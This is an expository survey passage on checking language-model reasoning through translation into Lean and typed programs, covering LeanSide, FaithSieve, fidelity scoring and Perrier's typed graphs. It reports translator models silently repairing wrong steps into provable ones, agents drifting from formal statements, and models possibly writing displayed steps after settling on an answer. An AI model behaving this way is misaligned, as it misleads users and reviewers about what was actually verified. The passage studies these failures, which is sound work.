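Each move from one line to the next corresponds to a piece of the prose. To find tactics that make each move, the system tries Lean's standard automatic ones first, then prompts the language model DeepSeek-R1. If the tactics fail or lead to the wrong state, the system sends the error back to the model. If the proof claimed divisibility by 8, the first two moves would still work, but the last would fail because n² = 4k² doesn't make n² divisible by 8. This would show that the error is in the final clause of the prose.

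Wang and colleagues used this method to prove 69.2% of the problems they tested from MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 proved 37.0% with 32 attempts and no chain, but the full system was also allowed far more attempts.

The system was meant to prove theorems, and it can lose the original argument in the process. A successful proof therefore shows only that some argument works, which may not be the displayed one. Before translation, DeepSeek-R1 rewrites the prose into a form that suits Lean. Replacing words like "obviously" with explicit steps is mostly harmless, but the model also regenerates proofs that are not rigorous. One original proof used an inequality between averages to bound an expression in three numbers that add up to 12, while the Lean version tries every combination. When the system can't reach an intermediate state, it drops that state and looks for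 any proof of the goal. The rewriting helps considerably, since the success rate without it was 62.1%, though on a slightly smaller budget.

### Showing the author the formal reading

LeanSide gives priority to following the author's own argument. Guo and colleagues designed it for undergraduates who don't know Lean. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one, and a preprocessor resolves references, labels each part as a declaration or an assertion, and splits the assertions into minimal claims. A second module writes a lemma for each claim, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover runs only after the lemmas are written, so the search for a proof does not shape the statement. If every lemma is proved, the prover also tries to combine them into a proof of the whole theorem, to check whether the student's argument is complete.

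All these modules run on language models, and students need answers quickly. Guo and colleagues therefore used fast models and supported them with a library of small lemmas prepared for each problem.

The last module, the informalizer, turns each Lean statement back into prose. It receives the Lean code and any error messages, but never the student's proof. Withholding the proof helps fidelity because a model that saw the original sentence might repeat it and hide a mistranslation.

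When a student clicks on a step, a panel beside the proof describes in words what Lean received. A step may have several readings, each labeled with a term such as "Repeat Known" and marked green if Lean verified it. The panel also shows how the system interpreted ambiguous references, and another click opens the Lean code. For the student, this works much like a presentation in the infoview, but the link is weaker because it records how a model interpreted the text rather than how a program produced it.

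### How often the translation was wrong

Guo and colleagues tested LeanSide in a university linear algebra course. Their analysis covers 23 two-hour sessions, in which students wrote 137 proofs, revised them in response to the feedback, and said whether each formal reading matched what they meant. People who knew the course material then compared the steps with the Lean code.

| Step | Number | Mistranslated | Rate |
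|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Wrong | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |
| Total | 1,155 | 40 | 3.5% |

Mistranslations were concentrated in the wrong steps, where they do the most harm, so the overall rate understates the problem. Wrong steps made up 10% of all steps but 55% of the mistranslated ones, which means a wrong step was about eleven times as likely to be mistranslated as a correct one.

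Small error rates also add up over a long argument. If each step has a 1.7% chance of mistranslation and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps of a correct argument are translated correctly is (1 − 18/1,038)²⁰, or about 70%. If one of the 20 steps is wrong, the chance falls to 58%. Real errors probably cluster, because one misread symbol can affect several lemmas. At the same average error rate, clustering would leave more arguments with no errors and the rest with more errors each.

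The count of 40 depends on how errors caused by missing types are classified. Some students wrote P = UΣV without giving the dimensions of U, Σ and V, and LeanSide sometimes typed them as real numbers. Guo and colleagues say this could count as either a mistranslation or a failed check, and they chose failed check. Someone interested in fidelity might well choose mistranslation, since the resulting statement is no longer about matrices.

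LeanSide failed to verify 40 of the 1,020 correct steps with good translations. It accepted one wrong step because the preprocessor had labeled it as a repetition of a known fact, which LeanSide does not check. Sorting declarations from assertions therefore determines which steps are checked, and a wrong label can hide an error just as a bad translation can.

Students wrote these proofs, which tend to be more fragmented than a model's chain of thought, so the exact rates may not carry over to models. But the cause of the difference between correct and wrong steps doesn't depend on who wrote them.

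### Why wrong steps get repaired

Twelve of the mistranslations silently corrected small slips. A typical slip was a missing transpose, the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Suppose Q is a 3×2 matrix and a student expands ‖Qx‖² as xᵀQQx instead of xᵀQᵀQx. The product QQ is undefined because the dimensions don't match. In Lean, the dimensions are part of a matrix's type, so a statement containing QQ won't compile.

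The compile-and-retry loop then sends the error message back to the model with a request for a version that compiles. The simplest fix is to restore the transpose. The corrected statement compiles and the prover proves it, so the student's wrong formula is marked correct. Guo and colleagues had told the model to keep the student's meaning even when it was incorrect, but a wrong formula could never pass the loop.

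Types are partly responsible here, because they expose the error immediately, which lets the loop remove it. In the even-number step with an 8, `8 ∣ n ^ 2` compiles on the first attempt, so the loop leaves it unchanged.

Training can lead a translator to repair an invalid step even without a compile error. Cornish and colleagues altered valid steps from model-written solutions to make them invalid, then gave both versions to eight translators. All four models fine-tuned for translation often turned invalid steps into provable statements. Goedel translated valid steps most successfully but was also the most likely to repair invalid ones. Cornish and colleagues consider this a likely side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs.

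Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer silent repairs. Goedel also repaired errors introduced by a simple rule, such as changing a number, more often than errors written by a language model. On the three harder sets of problems, its rate of provable results was 9 to 11 percentage points higher for the rule-based errors, perhaps because they are easier to recognize and undo.

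One possible remedy is to stop trying to fix every compile error. When Claude 4 translated the donut problem, it called a Lean function that doesn't exist. That was the translator's mistake, so a retry is appropriate. But if the translation multiplies matrices whose dimensions don't match, the mistake may be the author's, and then the type error is the result of the check. Telling the two apart requires going back to the original sentence, which isn't part of the compiler's input.

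### Whether readers notice

LeanSide's display gives the step's author a chance to catch unfaithful translations that would otherwise go unnoticed in the loop. The students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. If these rates apply to all 1,155 steps, students would have caught about 33 bad translations and wrongly rejected about 145 good ones, because faithful translations were far more common. The displayed reading nearly always looks different from the original, so a student has to work out whether the two are mathematically equivalent.

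The repair sometimes helped. In 11 rounds of revision, students found their own mistake by noticing that the verified formula differed from what they had written. Guo and colleagues also saw three cases in which a student overlooked a mistranslation, and all three led to unproductive revisions. Usually the system had proved the altered claim and marked it green while the student focused on steps with error messages, so silent repairs tend to appear in the steps readers check least.

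LeanSide now requires students to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every reading before they submit. Most students left this until the end, when a bad translation might already have blocked later steps. Asking after every run would catch problems sooner, but Guo and colleagues expected it to become tedious.

The students seemed to understand what a green mark does not establish. One had rated their confidence in a proof at 2 out of 5, remained doubtful when LeanSide verified it, and became more confident only after comparing each reading with the intended meaning. Another opened the Lean code and found that a step held trivially because both sides reduced to 0 = 0. A third learned that the prover had used the final conclusion to prove an earlier step, which made the argument circular.

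### What resists translation

Some steps have no good translation, sometimes because a definition is missing. *MathAdv* reports that some problems in Riemannian geometry cannot yet be stated in Lean because Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts. Liu and colleagues found geometry and combinatorics harder to express than algebra or number theory, and only 873 of their 30,809 statements were geometric. Some conventions of mathematical writing suit human readers but are hard to formalize, such as "without loss of generality", which Wang and colleagues mention. Bigger libraries and better translators should reduce these problems.

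Other sentences leave out something that a typed statement needs. All of these could turn up in a chain of thought about even numbers:

| Sentence | Kind | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's try squaring n." | plan | a claim that could be true or false |
| "It probably works for 8 too." | hunch | a degree of confidence |
| "n² is roughly 1,000." | estimate | a margin of error |
| "Multiples of 3 behave the same way." | analogy | the property that carries over |
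| "Squaring is the nicest approach." | value judgment | a standard for "nicest" |

A translator can nearly always produce a typed statement by filling in what the step leaves unclear. If it drops "probably" from the hunch, the result is `8 ∣ n ^ 2`, which is false and stronger than what the sentence claimed. The analogy could mean that squares of multiples of 3 are divisible by 9, which is true, or by 4, which is false. Whichever the translator picks, the kernel then checks a detail that the writer never supplied. If the model wrote typed steps from the start, no translation would be needed, but a plan would still have no truth value.

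Guo and colleagues found that, besides silent repair, the main cause of mistranslation was turning vague, trivial or non-propositional steps into stronger claims. One student argued loosely that it is "strictly better to allocate more weight to the largest eigenvector". LeanSide returned precise propositions about the weights and a constraint on them, and the student said this made the proof more robust. Such a reading is a good suggestion for someone still working on a proof, but it overstates what the original sentence meant.

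Outside mathematics, the best coverage figures come from problems that come with a predefined vocabulary. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 1,514 human-written steps from 386 derivations and translated them into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. It obtained usable translations for 1,371 steps, or 90.6%. Most failures occurred because the problem's vocabulary couldn't express the claim, and only one formula failed to parse. An automated solver checked 1,305 of the translated steps and found that 1,075, or 71% of the original 1,514, followed from the support they cited. Some of the other steps may follow from premises the writer didn't cite.

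Ordinary reasoning has no predefined formal vocabulary, so the translator has to invent one and use it consistently. If it writes "large" for animals in one statement and "big" in the next, a solver will treat these as two unrelated properties. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) addresses this by translating the premises, steps and conclusion in a single pass.

The premises also need a source. *VeriCoT* (2025) lists them beside the formal version of each step. In one example, a model argued that certain channels in cell membranes could be used to deliver drugs because they can carry large polymer molecules. According to the listed premises, those molecules are above 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and the channels can carry only molecules of 1,000 daltons or less, so the step contradicted the premises. A logical check can prove that contradiction, but it can't show whether either figure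 is right or how much evidence would make the channels promising for drug delivery.

Law is a natural candidate for formalization because it has explicit rules. Guo and colleagues suggest that a tax version of LeanSide could treat each application of a rule as one unit, taking the taxpayer's facts as given and checking whether the stated consequence follows. But *Law And Order* (2026), which translates tax law into programs, warns that a well-formed program may encode a different rule from the one in the legal text. The program could then derive every consequence correctly from the wrong rule.

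## Checking that the typed statement says what the sentence said

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, not the English sentence behind it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would eventually find the mistake. A mistranslation does more harm when the resulting statement is provable, because trying to prove it may not reveal the error.

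### How a provable statement can differ from the sentence

Suppose a model writes the false step "n is even, so n² is divisible by 8" about an integer n. Each change below produces a well-typed statement that Lean can prove.

| Change | Lean statement | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Added assumption | `Even n → 4 ∣ n → 8 ∣ n ^ 2` | if n = 4k, then n² = 16k² |
| Weaker conclusion | `Even n → 4 ∣ n ^ 2` | if n = 2k, then n² = 4k² |
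| Reversed implication | `8 ∣ n ^ 2 → Even n` | odd numbers have odd squares |
| Changed quantifier | `∃ n : ℤ, Even n ∧ 8 ∣ n ^ 2` | n = 4 is an example |
| Impossible hypotheses | `Even n → Odd n → 8 ∣ n ^ 2` | no integer is both even and odd |
| Wrong number type | `Even n → 8 ∣ n ^ 2`, with n real | 8 divides every real number |

Dropping an assumption usually makes a correct step false. Without `Even n`, the step "n is even, so n² is divisible by 4" becomes the claim that n² is divisible by 4 for every integer n, which fails for n = 1.

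How much a change matters depends on whether the prover proves or refutes the statement. Let S be the correct typed statement and T the one the translator wrote. A proof of T supports the sentence if T implies S, and a refutation of T counts against the sentence if S implies T. If the translator adds an assumption, S implies T but T may not imply S, so a refutation carries over to the sentence but a proof may not. If the translator drops an assumption, a proof carries over but a refutation may not. Both are guaranteed to carry over only if S and T are equivalent.

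### The same formula in different number types

Using the wrong number type can change the result of even simple arithmetic. In Lean, subtracting or dividing natural numbers has to give a natural number, so 3 - 5 is 0 and 7 / 2 is 3.

| Expression | Natural numbers | Integers | Rational numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 7 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| (5 − 7) + 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 / 2 + 1 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

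If a word problem has someone with $5 spend $7, a translation into natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, could end in a valid proof that the balance is $0. Switching to integers gives the correct balance of -$2, but division would still drop remainders.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this behavior to build a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number N above 2 is the sum of two primes p and q. The Lean version replaces the equation p + q = N with a truncated difference, in effect p + q − N = 0. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even N from 6 upward. For N = 20, the difference is 6 − 20, which is 0 in the natural numbers. The proof passed all six kernel checks in an online verification tool because it is a valid proof of the statement as typed. When Karazoupis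 checked 999,998 even values of N with exact integers, 3 + 3 equaled N only for N = 6.

### Checking one inference at a time

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a numbered proof in English and either identifies the first wrong step or reports that the proof is correct. It takes its notion of a state from the work on translating proofs through chains of states, which Ziyu Wang also led. The system uses Lean as one source of evidence and tries to avoid two kinds of mismatch.

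A *locality mismatch* occurs when Lean proves a broader claim than the one in question. For example, given the argument "n is even, so n² is divisible by 8, so n² is divisible by 4," Lean can prove that the square of an even number is divisible by 4, but that proof skips the false claim that n² is divisible by 8. A *semantic mismatch* occurs when the Lean statement means something different from the claim, as in the examples above.

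To deal with locality, a language model first splits each step into smaller ones. The prompt forbids it to correct anything, and a separate check flags changed constants and missing words such as "only" or "unique". Even so, human experts audited 50 of these decompositions and found that only 43 preserved the proof's first error, so in the other seven the evidence had changed before Lean was involved.

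The model then arranges the small steps into a *tree of proof states*. Each node is a state, and each edge is one inference. If a proof considers odd and even m separately, the tree splits into one branch that adds the assumption "m is odd" and another that adds "m is even", and each branch can have its own goal. Olympiad proofs produced about 16 inferences on average.

Running Lean on every inference would take a lot of compute, so a model rates how suspicious each one looks. FaithSieve concentrates on the earliest suspicious inference and up to six before it, since an error often becomes visible only after later steps have used it. It selected 31.5% of the inferences for closer checking. The selection included the first error in 23 of 25 sampled wrong proofs.

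FaithSieve turns each selected inference into one or more *typed obligations*. An obligation is an English statement of what the inference has to establish, and its type (not a Lean type) is the kind of inference, such as a rewrite, a case split or a witness (a specific object offered as an example). The type determines what FaithSieve checks, such as whether the cases in a case split cover every possibility or whether a witness has the required property. If one inference both introduces a fact and replaces the goal with an easier one, FaithSieve creates two obligations so that the new fact can't be used as a premise before it is established.

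FaithSieve sends purely numerical claims to a simple arithmetic checker. For other claims, a model writes a Lean statement and revises it until it compiles, and another model call scores its fidelity to the original claim. If the score is too low, the system sends back a list of the differences and asks for a new version. Only a statement that passes this *fidelity gate* reaches the prover, which does not change its wording. The prover tries to prove the statement when the inference looks right, and tries to prove its negation or find a counterexample when the inference looks wrong. If ten minutes pass without a result, FaithSieve records the obligation as inconclusive.

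### Computing the fidelity score

The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

fidelity = √(premises × conclusion) × overall

For the premise score, the checker lists the assumptions in the original claim, rates how well the Lean statement preserves each one, and averages the ratings. It computes the conclusion score the same way. A rating of 1 means the item is preserved exactly, 0.5 means a condition is missing, 0.25 means related symbols appear in a different claim, and 0 means the item is absent or wrong. The combined score is the square root of the product of the two scores, so it is 0 if either is 0, whereas an ordinary average of 1 and 0 would be 0.5.

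The overall score averages five ratings, which cover the inference, the objects, the direction of the implication, the roles of premises and conclusions, and whether the statement makes a mathematical claim or is just a trivial wrapper. Here is the calculation for two mistranslations of "n is even, so n² is divisible by 8", using plausible ratings under these rules.

| Component | 8 changed to 4 | Assumption `4 ∣ n` added |
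|---|---|---|
| "n is an integer" | 1 | 1 |
| "n is even" | 1 | 1 |
| Premise score | 1 | 1 |
| Conclusion score | 0.25 | 1 |
| Five overall ratings | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall score | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Fidelity | √0.25 × 0.8 = 0.40 | √1 × 0.9 = 0.90 |

The formula heavily penalizes the changed number but barely penalizes the added assumption, although both changes make a false step provable. The averages cover only the parts of the original claim, so an assumption that appears only in the Lean version has no rating of its own. A strict checker might lower the rating for "n is even" to 0.5 because the new assumption strengthens it, but the score would still be √0.75 × 0.9 = 0.78. FaithSieve also rejects any statement with a low rating for direction, logical roles or conclusion, whatever its score, but in this example those ratings are all 1.

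### What Lean evidence added

Wang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-4o's proofs of 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. Experts had marked the first error in each proof that had one. An answer counted as exact if it named the marked step or correctly reported that the proof had no error. In *direct judging*, the model read the whole proof and answered at once.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
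|---|---|---|
| Full FaithSieve | 81.43% | 74.00% |
| Local inferences, no formal checks | 73.43% | 71.14% |
| Direct judging | 72.29% | 53.71% |
| Fidelity gate off or loosened | 70.86% | 70.86% |
| No local inferences | 60.86% | 62.29% |

With GPT-5.4, the full system judged 285 proofs correctly. Without the gate it judged 248 correctly, fewer than the 257 with no formal checks at all. Ungated Lean evidence was therefore no improvement over using the English alone. It is less clear whether it made the results worse, because the difference was nine proofs for GPT-5.4 and only one for the smaller Qwen model. The experiment also loosened a second threshold, for the system's confidence that a claim was translatable, so the fidelity score may not account for the whole 37-proof improvement.

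Removing the local inferences reduced accuracy more. GPT-5.4 then judged 213 proofs correctly, 40 fewer than when it judged the proofs directly, even though the fidelity gate was still on. Evidently, an accurate translation of an overly broad claim can also mislead a judge.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting fewer correct proofs. With GPT-5.4, direct judging rejected 33 of the 153 correct proofs and full FaithSieve rejected 14, while each accepted 8 of the 197 wrong ones. FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens as direct judging, but the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. In a test with Qwen on 200 problems from another benchmark, a vote among 241 direct judgments used about as many tokens as FaithSieve but was right 51% of the time, compared with 61% for FaithSieve.

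### How often the gate was wrong

Two experts compared 135 of FaithSieve's Lean statements with the claims they were supposed to express, without seeing the gate's decisions.

| Experts' judgment | Gate accepted | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 105 | 10 |
| Mistranslated | 13 | 7 |

The gate accepted 91% of the accurate statements, but also 65% of the mistranslated ones. As a result, it reduced the share of mistranslated statements only from 14.8% (20 of 135) to 11.0% (13 of 118). The 65% is a rough estimate because the sample had only 20 mistranslations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%.

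Of the 13 mistranslations that passed the gate, six were vacuous or trivial, five had added or strengthened assumptions, and five had weaker conclusions, with some falling into more than one group. All of these changes tend to make a statement easier to prove, so the prover is unlikely to catch them. Wang and colleagues accept that the gate cannot guarantee a faithful translation and recommend keeping a link from each formal result to the claim it came from.

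### Other ways to compare a statement with its sentence

A Lean statement can be checked by translating it back into English, as LeanSide does, although its students still missed about one in six mistranslations. The English version can also hide a mistranslation. An informalizer could reasonably render Karazoupis's `p + q - N = 0` as "p and q add up to N", because that is what the formula means in ordinary mathematics.

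Another approach is to have Lean prove that two formal statements are equivalent. Jana and colleagues scored their translation system this way, requiring a proof in each direction between its output and a reference statement. Their system improved on the model they started from by 31.14% on this measure but by only 1.64% on whether the output passed the type check, so type-checking alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement in meaning.

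An equivalence proof can succeed even when two statements mean different things, because in logic any two true statements are equivalent, and so are any two false ones. A prover can show that "the square of an even number is divisible by 4" is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4 by proving each separately. The proof is good evidence of shared meaning only if the prover derives one statement from the other without proving or refuting either on its own. This is harder to ensure for single reasoning steps, which are often easy to prove or refute. The method also needs a trusted reference statement, which a newly written step doesn't have. Comparing two machine translations instead reveals where they disagree, but it misses errors they share, such as both wrongly making n a real number.

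Trying specific values takes little effort and catches some serious errors. Setting N = 20 exposes the false Goldbach statement, and setting every base to 0 exposes the false Fermat statement. The values should be chosen from the cases the sentence covers, because the Lean statement may leave some of them out. If a translator adds the assumption `4 ∣ n` to the claim about 8, every value the Lean statement covers satisfies the claim. Trying n = 2 exposes the error, since the sentence covers that value and the Lean statement excludes it.

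A related test is to find at least one object that satisfies all the hypotheses, which shows that they can be met together. This can be difficult in advanced mathematics. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) presents a result about certain curved spaces along with about 240,000 lines of Lean, but the project contains no formal example of a space that meets its geometric hypotheses. Mathematicians know of such spaces, but it remains to be shown in Lean that the project's own definitions allow one.

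Some projects combine these methods, including a Lean project on Seiberg–Witten theory, a topic in theoretical physics. Its listing on Reservoir, Lean's package index, includes instructions for reviewers. A program confirms that the project's quotations match the source paper, a fidelity review covers the meaning, and 278 numerical checks test the formulas independently.

### Expert reading

An expert who knows both Lean and the subject can notice an omission that no automatic comparison would check for. According to Xena, such a person can usually read a formal statement easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib.

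The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, is a more extreme case. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a proof of about 43.1 million lines. The Xena post estimates that understanding the theorem requires the definitions in about 5,600 of them. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore needs to read only about one line in 7,700. In November 2026, however, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

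Buzzard considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. This reasoning works for errors that make the theorem false or harder to prove, but not for a definition of "simple group" that is too narrow, because the theorem would then cover fewer groups.

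Sometimes the mismatch is much larger. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the whole result had been checked.

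Authors can prevent this confusion by describing their formal theorems in words. *A Categorical Approach to Four Problems in Control Theory* (2026) does this for each result and notes where the Lean version is weaker than the version in the text. For two of its problems, Lean checks only components and special cases, and an ordinary written argument covers the rest.

In long projects, statements need repeated checking because agents can alter them as they work. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, call this *statement drift*. Their agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days under human supervision, with a shared plan and repeated reviews to prevent drift. The finished version corrects side conditions and error bounds in the published proof. A formal statement can therefore differ from its source for good reason, but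 unless someone records the difference, readers will attribute the corrected claim to the original text.

### What the Yang–Mills reviewers had to read

In autumn 2026 OpenAI produced a machine-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the proof by five outside experts. A computer had already confirmed that the formal proof was valid. The hard question for the reviewers was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

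On November 3, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formalization with the informal account of the proof. By November 25 they had found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

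An existence theorem can be too weak even if every condition in it is correct. If the list of conditions is too short, an unintended object may meet them all, as the primes 3 and 3 do in the false Goldbach statement. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) constructed a free quantum field in Lean and proved that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. Particles in a free field don't interact, so this is a much simpler theory than Yang–Mills. But the free field is enough to prove a theorem whose only requirement is that some quantum field satisfies those axioms. Someone has to know what distinguishes Yang–Mills theory to notice that a condition is missing.

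In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an external force. The proof came with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists comparing the two statements as part of the outside review.

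A single step in a chain of thought is usually far easier to read than these theorems. Human experts have already checked Mathlib's definitions of `Even` and `∣`, so someone who reads Lean can compare the even-number statement with its sentence in seconds. The difficulty is the number of steps, since at one minute each, an expert would need more than 500 hours to read the Lean statements that compiled in Safe's test.

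## Having the model write typed reasoning from the start

If the model wrote each step as a typed object, a program could check the model's own text without a second model translating it first, which might misread or repair it. Perrier built a system like this for arithmetic word problems in October 2025.

### A typed shopping sum

Suppose apples cost $3 each, and Dana buys four apples and a $5 loaf of bread. How much does she spend? In Perrier's system, GPT-5 writes its solution as a small program with premises, operations and an answer, which a fixed procedure displays like this:

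```text
Premise v1: 3    [usd]
Premise v2: 4    [count]
Premise v3: 5    [usd]
t1: 3 × 4 = 12   [usd]
t2: 12 + 5 = 17  [usd]
Therefore: 17    [usd]
```

Each line follows a *rule schema*, a template with declared input and output types. `Extract-Number` turns text into a rational number, `Compute-Add` turns two rational numbers into one, and `Therefore` turns a number into an answer. Values also carry units. Addition requires matching units, multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and the rules forbid dividing by dollars.

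The checker then builds a *typed reasoning graph*, which has one kind of node for values and another for operations. Here 3 and 4 lead to a multiplication, which leads to 12. Then 12 and 5 lead to an addition, which leads to 17. From the graph, the checker computes:

- coverage, the share of steps that fit into the graph
- evidence validity, the share of steps whose preconditions hold, such as having two numeric inputs
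- unit validity, the share of operations with consistent units
- whether a path leads from the premises to the answer, and how long the shortest one is

Perrier's *relaxed gate* accepts a program if its evidence validity is at least 0.30 and a path exists. The *strict gate* requires a path, consistent numbers, and at least 0.80 for both evidence validity and unit validity. (Another passage in the paper gives different thresholds, including 0.50 for coverage.) Here is how the gates treat three versions of Dana's last operation:

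| Last operation | Valid units | Relaxed gate | Strict gate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 usd + 5 usd = 17 | 2 of 2 | accepts | accepts | right |
| 12 usd + 5 count = 17 | 1 of 2 | accepts | rejects | right |
| 12 usd − 5 usd = 7 | 2 of 2 | accepts | accepts | wrong |

In the second version, the model labels the price of the bread as a count, so the program adds dollars to a number of items. Unit validity falls to 0.5, and the strict gate rejects a correct answer. The third version subtracts the price of the bread instead of adding it. Its units match, so both gates accept a wrong answer.

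Perrier works through a case like the second, in which a program subtracts a count of 60 from $500. The relaxed gate accepts the program because the invalid subtraction is still on the path to the answer. But Perrier also writes that the checker excludes invalid steps from the graph. If it did so here, no path would reach the answer and both gates would reject the program.

### What the gates achieved

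Perrier tested this on 199 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. GPT-5 wrote three programs for each problem, and the system took the most common answer among the programs that passed the gate. If none passed, it gave no answer. The baseline also used three samples, but each contained only an answer.

| Method | Problems right | Problems with an accepted program |
|---|---|---|
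| Relaxed gate | 139 (69.8%) | 140 |
| Strict gate | 108 (54.3%) | 112 |
| Answer only | 39 (19.6%) | not applicable |

Almost all the misses were abstentions. The relaxed gate left 59 problems unanswered and got only one of the others wrong.

Individual programs that passed the relaxed gate were right 87.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for those it rejected. For the strict gate, the figures were 91.6% and 42.4%. Passing a gate was therefore good evidence of a right answer. However, three runs on each of 199 problems make 597 runs, and Perrier's table covers 1,200. Of those runs, 63.5% were right, but a vote over all runs without any gate was right on only 35.7% of the problems. With three runs per problem, a vote fails only if at most one run was right, so at most 57% of the runs could have been right. The two figures must come from different sets of runs.

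The gain of 50 percentage points is hard to interpret because the baseline wrote no reasoning at all, so the comparison combines the effect of writing steps with the effect of assigning types to them. Perrier's code includes a stage for running ordinary chain-of-thought baselines, but they aren't in the results table. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than GPT-5, on 100 GSM8K problems. They scored 90% to 97% with an ordinary chain of thought and 91% to 96% in JSON, a structured data format. GPT-5 would probably have beaten 69.8% by reasoning in plain prose. Perrier mentions that the API often cut outputs short, which may have lowered the scores.

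Perrier also tested the system without type checking, and accuracy fell to 41.2%. The drop is better evidence that the checks helped this system, but it doesn't show that typed reasoning is more accurate than prose.

### From well-typed to faithful

Perrier's larger claim is that a well-typed trace certifies "computational faithfulness". The argument needs three premises:

1. A well-typed program is a proof of the proposition that its type expresses.
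2. A certified trace is a well-typed program that leads from the problem's numbers to the answer.
3. A model that displays such a program reached its answer by carrying out that computation.

The first premise is propositions as types, the idea Lean relies on. It achieves little here because the types express so little. Dana's program has the type of a dollar amount, so it proves only that some dollar amount exists, which $7 would prove as well as $17.

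The second premise is only partly true, because a certified program does not have to be well-typed throughout. The strict gate allows preconditions to fail in up to 20% of the steps, and the relaxed gate in up to 70%.

Faithfulness depends on the third premise, which Perrier didn't test. The experiments used GPT-5 through its API and recorded no activations. GPT-5 also wrote the typed program directly from the problem, so the program isn't a record of an earlier computation. The answer is the last part of the text GPT-5 wrote. The design doesn't prevent the model from working out 17 first and then writing operations that lead to it.

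More checking of the same kind would not help, because the checker receives only the text, as it does with a Lean proof. It would also accept Dana's program if the model had copied 17 from a leaked answer key and then filled in steps to fit.

The correlation between passing a gate and being right also doesn't show whether the model relied on its displayed steps. Easy problems probably lead to both tidy programs and correct answers, which would produce the same correlation either way.

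Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, built small models whose prose often didn't match their checked claims. The models wrote an explanation of some code along with structured claims about it. Given a sorting program, one model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the input's length, but its prose read, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." The prose gave the correct running time in only about 18% of the examples reviewed. Ananthula and Kumarappan had deliberately trained the models on mismatched explanations, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary models. But it does show that a correct formal claim doesn't guarantee that the text beside it is correct.

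Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, makes the narrower claim that Lean certificates verify the computations around a language model "rather than the model itself". In one test, an AI agent proposed typed actions on a set of files, and a Lean-checked program decided whether to allow them. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns. The typed text has a definite effect here because a program acts on it.

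### Letting an interpreter produce the answer

Reasoning can have the same kind of effect if a program runs it. In the method introduced by *PAL* (2022), the model writes Python and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. The examples in the prompt omit the final answers, so the model learns to write a program and leave the calculation to the interpreter. Dana's problem becomes:

```python
apple_price = 3
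apples = 4
bread = 5
answer = apple_price * apples + bread
```

Changing `apples` to 6 changes the answer to 23, whatever number the model predicted. The displayed program produces the answer, a property Perrier's certificate lacks. This property doesn't depend on types. Python would also add 12 dollars to 5 items, since it has no record of the units.

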